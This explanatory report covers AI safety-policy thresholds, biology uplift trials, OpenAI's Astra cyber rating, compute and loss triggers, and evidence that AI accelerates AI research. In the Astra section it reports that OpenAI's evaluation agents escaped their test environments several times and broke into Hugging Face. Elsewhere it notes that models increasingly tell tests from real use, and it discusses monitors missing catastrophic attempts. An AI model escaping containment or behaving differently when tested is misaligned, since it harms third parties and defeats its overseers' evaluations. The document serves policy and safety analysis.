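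The decision therefore depended on the burden of proof. If Anthropic had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, it could have released the model without the extra safeguards based on the same data.

### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

A written plan is much easier to produce than a working experiment. In 2026, the research organisation Active Site reported a randomised trial that ran in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together represented a longer piece of biological work. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

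| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the task with the largest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests modest help at most, but the trial was too small to show much about AI's effect on the whole workflow. Only nine people completed it, so the ratio of the groups' completion rates could be from about 0.2 to 2.8. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

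Another trial, by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The cause of the gap between the two trials is uncertain because they used different tasks and models. The obvious explanation is hands-on work, since a novice who copies a correct answer still has to carry out the experiment. If so, written tests will exaggerate how close a model is to enabling real harm, and are more useful as an early warning than as proof of danger.

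A null result from such a trial goes out of date quickly. By November 2026, the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 24 points ahead of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index doesn't measure help in a laboratory, so the gain doesn't show that today's models would help novices more, but the trial can't rule that out. A finding that a model does help stays relevant for longer, because later models are rarely less capable.

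### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated every earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. Before resolving this uncertainty, OpenAI isolated the test environments, limited Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened security for the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to run a copy), and monitored every run in which the model worked as an agent. It also stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet these conditions.

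On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release but would give the full cyber abilities only to a limited group of testers. The model came out two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

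Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold therefore changed how the company developed and released the model but did not stop its release 27 days after the first warning. Someone who expects a "critical" rating to keep a model off the market would call this a failure. A defender of the policy could reply that the threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, and that security teams can use a capable model to find and fix flaws before attackers do, but this reply is convincing only if the limits on access hold.

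A threshold that restricts only public release can't prevent harm during testing, which is a good reason to apply precautions earlier. Constantin reports that in the three weeks before the August announcement, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their test environments at least three times and once broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

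### Vague, movable and late

Critics object that the thresholds are too vague to hold a company to. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. The median policy scored 18% across their 65 criteria, and Anthropic's scored highest with 34%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. The scores cover written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

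One argument for vague thresholds is that a precise test can measure the wrong thing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they might miss new dangers or trigger precautions long before a model was dangerous. It now has to argue that a model is safe, using the best evidence available. This is flexible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has applied the same standard to each model. A company could keep a broadly defined threshold and still publish, before testing each model, which results it would accept as evidence that the model has crossed it.

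A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024, it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require the stronger safeguards. It has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated AI research, most recently in July 2026. Under the July wording, a constant overall rate of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

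These changes are weak evidence of bad faith, even though they look convenient for a company near a threshold. Anthropic publishes its reasons, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has since declared the research threshold met based on models it expects to build. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, while it was still assessing Astra. A rewrite after a security breach may well make the rules stricter. To check whether it does, outsiders need to see the old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each change.

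The most serious objection is that a company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold until afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

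Safety policies usually include a *safety margin*, which triggers precautions before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests its models every six months, needs two more months to put safeguards in place, and believes that a model with a 40-hour time horizon would be dangerous. After a model passes a test, the horizon could grow for eight months before the safeguards are ready. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow 4.7-fold in that time, so the company has to act at 8.6 hours instead of 40. Testing every three months would let it wait until about 15 hours.

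This margin covers only the delay. Test errors or a sudden jump in ability would require a bigger one, but that means accepting the drawbacks of precautions before they are needed. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, Constantin reports, and filters for dangerous biology also block some legitimate researchers.

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company does more testing and starts work on safeguards earlier. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgment, not the critical level. Anthropic's first policy used a fixed margin of a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The company dropped the number in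 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase. The reliability of a safety margin depends on that kind of forecast, which requires a continuous measure of ability.

### What depends on staying below the line

If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, a company can call it safe without knowing much about its goals. METR examined an argument of this kind in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if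 it were higher.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on that limit. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a later model can certainly carry out the plan and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%, which is 50 times as high. This is why METR could agree that the risk was low and still find the evidence about alignment inadequate.

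Outsiders may struggle to judge how soon AI's limited ability will stop keeping the risk down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is one of the safeguards that would have to keep the risk down once limited ability no longer does.

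### Compute or capability?

Laws often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26. A company can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test.

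However, compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from better methods rather than more compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. A fixed limit on compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models.

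In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computer clusters, since smaller clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A commenter pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26. That weakens the point about today's frontier, but efficiency gains would still let smaller clusters train equally capable models later.

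The type of training also matters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training, yet greatly improved performance on hard problems. Adding up all the operations counts both kinds of training equally, even though a small amount of reasoning training can improve performance much more than the same amount of initial training.

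Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another trigger in November 2026. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. Raising e to the power of the average gives the *perplexity*. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

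Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of these measurements, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute because it reflects efficiency gains. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

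Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response, finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore be on opposite sides of a cyber threshold.

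| Trigger | When a company can measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Gains from better methods |
| Pretraining loss | During the first stage of training | Abilities gained from later training |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Governments could use training compute to decide which models companies must test, and the test results to decide which precautions those models need. The compute threshold would then only have to be low enough to include every model that might be dangerous. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it will remain low enough for longer, but it also requires companies to assess more models that turn out to be harmless.

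## Has AI crossed the threshold of speeding up AI research?

Anthropic is probably close to the AI research threshold in its own safety policy and may have crossed it, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell. AI can be worth using for thousands of research tasks without making AI progress much faster, because researchers may spend the time they save waiting for experiments or doing work of little value. *Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI speeds up AI development. It matters for safety because each improved model could help build the next one, leaving companies and governments less time to prepare safeguards.

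### Anthropic's definition

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

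Unlike an uplift trial, this definition compares the present with the past, so the two can give different answers. Suppose the easiest improvements have run out, so progress without AI would have slowed to 70% of its old pace. If AI doubles that, research moves at 1.4 times the old pace, and Anthropic is still below the threshold.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR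 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Someone who knew only that the figure was below two would probably have assumed it was further below.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Zinner reports that Anthropic has now declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, which the definition allows because it includes the word "expects".

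### What METR found

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for using a staff survey. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. For its own assessment, published on 5 November, METR could also look at how fast the models were improving.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try them.

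The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

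METR used a continuous index to help judge whether Anthropic had crossed a usefulness threshold. The threshold is a rate of progress, so METR could not have used a pass-or-fail measure for this. But the answer depends on how the index is scaled. If a point gained recently represents 25% less progress than a point gained in 2024, the measured factor of 1.9 should be about 1.4.

METR tested for this kind of problem by varying its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and that most versions fitted the data about equally well. The narrower interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Even in that interval, a factor of two lies near the middle, so the index can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

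The estimated acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, puts recent growth at about 29 points a year, which implies earlier growth of about 15. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 18 points a year, the same recent growth would be a 1.6-fold acceleration.

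Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's concern that Anthropic's recent models may be overfitted to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

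AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

METR's overall judgment also relied on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster way to train models could speed up the whole industry, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on the most important points.

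There are some grounds for that trust. METR could disclose when a finding depended heavily on redacted information, and it reported that its team was not unanimous. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. On the other hand, METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

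### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, Cotra argues, because their work is only one of the things that drives progress. The argument measures progress in effective compute, or training compute times the efficiency of the training methods. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates (measured in doublings a year) add. Let c be the growth from training compute and s the growth from better software. Total progress is c + s. If c stays the same, the new rate of software progress, s′, has to satisfy

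c + s′ = 2(c + s)

so that

s′ / s = 2 + c/s

Software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast if software contributes twice as much growth as compute, and 3 times as fast if they contribute equally. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to L^α × E^(1−α), where L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and α measures how much labour matters relative to compute. If the two matter equally (α = 0.5), doubling software progress with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

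The equal weighting has a large effect on the result:

| Importance of labour (α) | Labour needed for 2 times the software progress | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times |

Cotra raises the estimate of 4 to 9 times to roughly 10 times for today, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Suppose that at the old pace, progress needs 1.5 times as much labour each year, and hiring provides it. At twice the pace, a year uses up two years' worth of ideas, so the labour needed grows 2.25-fold. Hiring still provides only a factor of 1.5, so AI has to provide another 1.5. An uplift of 6.3 would have to grow to about 9.4 within a year to keep progress at the new pace.

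The derivation depends even more on the factor of two it starts from. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.4 times as fast, the same algebra gives software progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour about 2.6 to 3.2 times as large. The derivation also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. If the company had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided, the labour needed at equal weighting would halve.

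Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with all their thinking, reading and meetings sped up. This is different from giving each researcher the help of nine colleagues. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a similar definition in April in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It defined a fourfold uplift as AI help that is as valuable to Anthropic as having technical staff who, without AI, could do four hours' work in every hour, and called an uplift of that size very unlikely at the time.

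In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, which is close to the factor of 10 that Cotra calculates. METR gives these answers little weight, and someone who saves most of a day on writing code may answer without considering time spent in meetings or waiting for results. The inputs to both numbers are too uncertain for one to confirm the other.

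A small randomised experiment gives firmer evidence on a much narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

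Everyone in the experiment had AI, so METR avoided the refusals that had spoiled its second productivity trial. But the experiment measures only the gain over an older model. Fable 5 could provide an uplift of 10 over no AI only if Opus 4.6 already provided about 5.6. The task also suits AI better than choosing what to research does, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

### Competing explanations

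METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

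Alternatively, Anthropic may have made a single large advance with its Mythos models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the index gain between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, equaled 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the expected gain over those two months was about half a doubling. If the gain came from a larger model trained with an unusually large amount of compute, the faster pace may not continue. For example, a company that normally gains 15 points a year and gets a one-off jump of 14 will appear to have nearly doubled its pace that year, then return to 15 the next.

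The newest data make it unlikely that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and didn't otherwise change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public models alone could be read that way. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that reading, and including the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

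A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the slope before, or 1.69 times if AI's help took ten weeks to affect new models. Both figures come from a quick reanalysis of noisy data. If they are right, Anthropic's progress did accelerate, but by clearly less than a factor of two.

Another possibility, which the blogger nostalgebraist argues for in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores did not until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore roughly doubled once, and the overall pace has not quadrupled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents,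 which were not good enough in 2024 to have caused it.

On this view, Anthropic's faster pace could last, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI is doing much of the research. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers, which fits this explanation fairly well. But the highest score in November was at the very top of the range projected from Epoch AI's trend since 2024, which is mild evidence of a second acceleration across the industry.

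Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, emphasises the compute that researchers use for experiments. This is separate from the compute used to train models, where METR ruled out faster growth. If AI lets researchers test ten times as many ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula like Cotra's, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

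Those weights roughly explain why. If labour and compute for experiments grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in the rate of software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. This assumes that Anthropic bought the extra compute, and an incentive to buy it is only indirect evidence that it did.

It is also debatable whether AI should get credit for compute the company bought because AI had made compute more valuable. It should if we want to know what would have happened without AI. But Anthropic's definition distinguishes AI automation from faster growth in compute, so the same purchase could be evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The definition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so the rival explanations matter more for forecasting the next few years than for deciding whether Anthropic has met its second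 condition.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Faster progress today doesn't guarantee that progress will keep getting faster. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate its own development, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more compute.

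Better models do more research work, which leads to further improvements in the models. Whether this feedback loop becomes a runaway process depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Suppose an initial gain of 10 index points leads to a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points, so AI has doubled the original gain without starting a runaway process. If the 10 points led to 12, and those to 14.4, the gains would keep growing. A company measuring its progress during the first round or two could find it hard to tell these cases apart.

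Davidson breaks the loop into three steps:

| Step | His view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of compute could still limit it |
| More research effort produces better models | A little stronger |

The second step is probably where Davidson and Tadepalli differ most. Davidson reasons that compute doesn't strictly limit progress, because extra labour has already doubled the pace without faster growth in compute. If compute for experiments also grew faster, as Tadepalli suggests, the evidence against such a limit is weaker. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't use them to settle the disagreement.

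In his third step, Davidson considers the possibility that progress has simply become easier, for example because reinforcement learning gave large improvements for little effort. In that case, researchers would have needed less extra labour than Cotra calculates. But easier progress would still strengthen the feedback loop, because any given amount of AI research would produce a larger improvement. So even someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration can't ignore the acceleration when forecasting.

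Some improvements to training methods also work much better on large models than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. If much progress depends on such methods, AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute would progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. Davidson expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress, and he asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

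Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Current estimates don't justify confidence in that date, because the size of the acceleration, its cause and the strength of the feedback loop are all uncertain. Davidson thinks that even if the loop doesn't sustain itself, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and that society can't handle progress that fast.

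### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses a different kind of threshold. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

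OpenAI's definition describes what the system can do, while Anthropic's describes how fast the company's models improve. OpenAI could therefore have built the intern without doubling its pace of progress. Its definition also gives no success rate. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided in October. An agent can be well worth using at that rate, but people may expect an "intern" to finish most of its tasks.

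OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a researcher worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns that this doesn't mean research is three times as fast, because running time doesn't measure discoveries or better models. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method in the same time.

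Daily spending has similar problems. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, researchers at the company's 90th percentile of AI use reached about $7,500 a day by mid-August, double the level five weeks earlier. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and Udinmwen gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 230 working days, $7,500 a day comes to about $1.7 million. Spending on this scale is good evidence that OpenAI expects agents to be valuable, but the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and the researchers who use them don't pay at all.

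Speeding up one stage of research helps little if the next takes as long as before. If an experiment takes two days to code and eight to run, an agent that writes the code ten times as fast gets the researcher results only 1.2 times as fast. Running several experiments at once would help, but only with enough compute. The extra experiments may also be less useful, since researchers used to skip them when each one took a day or two of work.

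OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In its November report, OpenAI separates research inputs and process from outputs, which include lines of code, experiments and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lines of code and experiments mostly measure how busy researchers and agents are. The index comes closer to measuring whether OpenAI's models are improving faster, so it is the most useful of the three for comparison with Anthropic's threshold, though it would leave the same questions about scale, baseline and cause unanswered.

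## Which measures gave early warning of useful coding agents?

Coding agents became useful for much professional programming around December 2025. Benchmark scores, capability indexes and time horizons had been rising quickly for a year or more, which was a warning that such a change might come, but none of them indicated the month. METR's controlled trials did not detect the change, and most of the growth in agents' output came after it.

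### Dating the change

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, said that AI agents "just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* collects similar accounts, including one from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells such agents.

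These accounts probably make the change look more sudden than it was, because someone who switched within weeks has a better story to tell than someone who switched over a year.

Records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, show a more gradual change. Agents often leave traces, such as a file of instructions for the agent or a line naming it as co-author of a *commit* (a saved set of changes). In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for these traces and estimated that 22–29% had used an agent by 21 February 2026. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several competitors came out. It slowed from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026.

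*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same research group, put the share at 15–19% in mid-October. So about two-thirds of the projects that had adopted agents by February had done so well before December. But a trace may mean only that somebody tried an agent. Among projects with agent-assisted commits, the median share of such commits was 6.7%, so most of the work in most of these projects still had no visible sign of an agent.

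The number of pull requests (proposed changes) that agents opened grew much more than the number of projects using them:

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened by agents | About 4 million | Over 17 million | 110 million |
| Share of all pull requests | not given | 17% | Over 40% |

The first two counts come from Claw Times (2026), which credits the news site The Information. The other figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

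GitHub considers its share a minimum, because it counts only agents it can detect. Its figures support this, since they imply that pull requests with no detected agent rose from roughly 85 million in March to as many as 165 million in September, and people are unlikely to have nearly doubled their output in six months without AI. But Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a public sign of an agent on only 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests in early November. GitHub can presumably detect agents that outsiders can't, but the true share is uncertain.

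Claude Code's usage and revenue also rose quickly after December. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, published on 5 February, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public GitHub commits, a figure that METR (2026) repeated later that month. Amplifying's *Claude Code* reported that the share had doubled in a month. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the product was by then earning over $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its full release.

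Epoch AI doesn't date its "Claude Code moment". December 2025 is a reasonable date for when agents became useful to many professionals, but individuals began to find them useful at different times from spring 2025 onwards. The change took at least a year across the profession, although Karpathy made it in a few weeks.

### What the measures showed at the time

The next table compares the measures in December 2025, six months earlier and six months later. One of the scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, comes from *AI R&D Automation* (2026), a summary of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The capability index values are estimates from Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year, not measured scores.

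| Measure | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 40–52% for the best models early in the year | Still rising | 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview | Led, with a false alarm |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 148 | About 155 | About 162 | Led, but showed no turning point |
| 50% time horizon | About 2 hours | About 5 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably | Led, but showed no turning point |
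| Controlled trials | Experienced developers 19% slower with AI | Second trial losing participants | Second trial's results published, but unreliable | Missed it |
| Projects with traces of agents | Growing at the fastest rate so far | Growth slower since September | More than twice the earlier rate among new projects | Led, then misled |
| Agents' pull requests | not given | Between 4 and 17 million a month | Between 17 and 110 million a month | Mostly lagged |

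The figure for new projects comes from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which used data from early April. New projects adopt agents more readily than old ones, so the figure doesn't mean adoption doubled everywhere.

SWE-bench scores gave the earliest warning, but anyone who expected agents to become useful once they solved half the problems would have been most of a year too early. The best models were already near that level when METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The capability index and the time horizon had both started growing faster in 2024, so in June 2025 they gave good reason to expect much better agents soon. However, the trend line rises seven points both in the six months before December and in the six months after, so it gives no reason to single out that month.

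METR's first trial was probably right about the tools of early 2025, but it missed the change because METR published no further estimate until February 2026. METR also reported then that developers were refusing to work without AI. A measure that detects a change early still gives outsiders no warning if the data are published late.

Developers' opinions were even more misleading. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that favourable views of AI tools fell from 70% to 60% in Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, and that 66% complained of answers that were almost right. Just before coding agents took off, someone who combined that survey with METR's first trial and the autumn slowdown on GitHub could reasonably have concluded that the agents were stalling.

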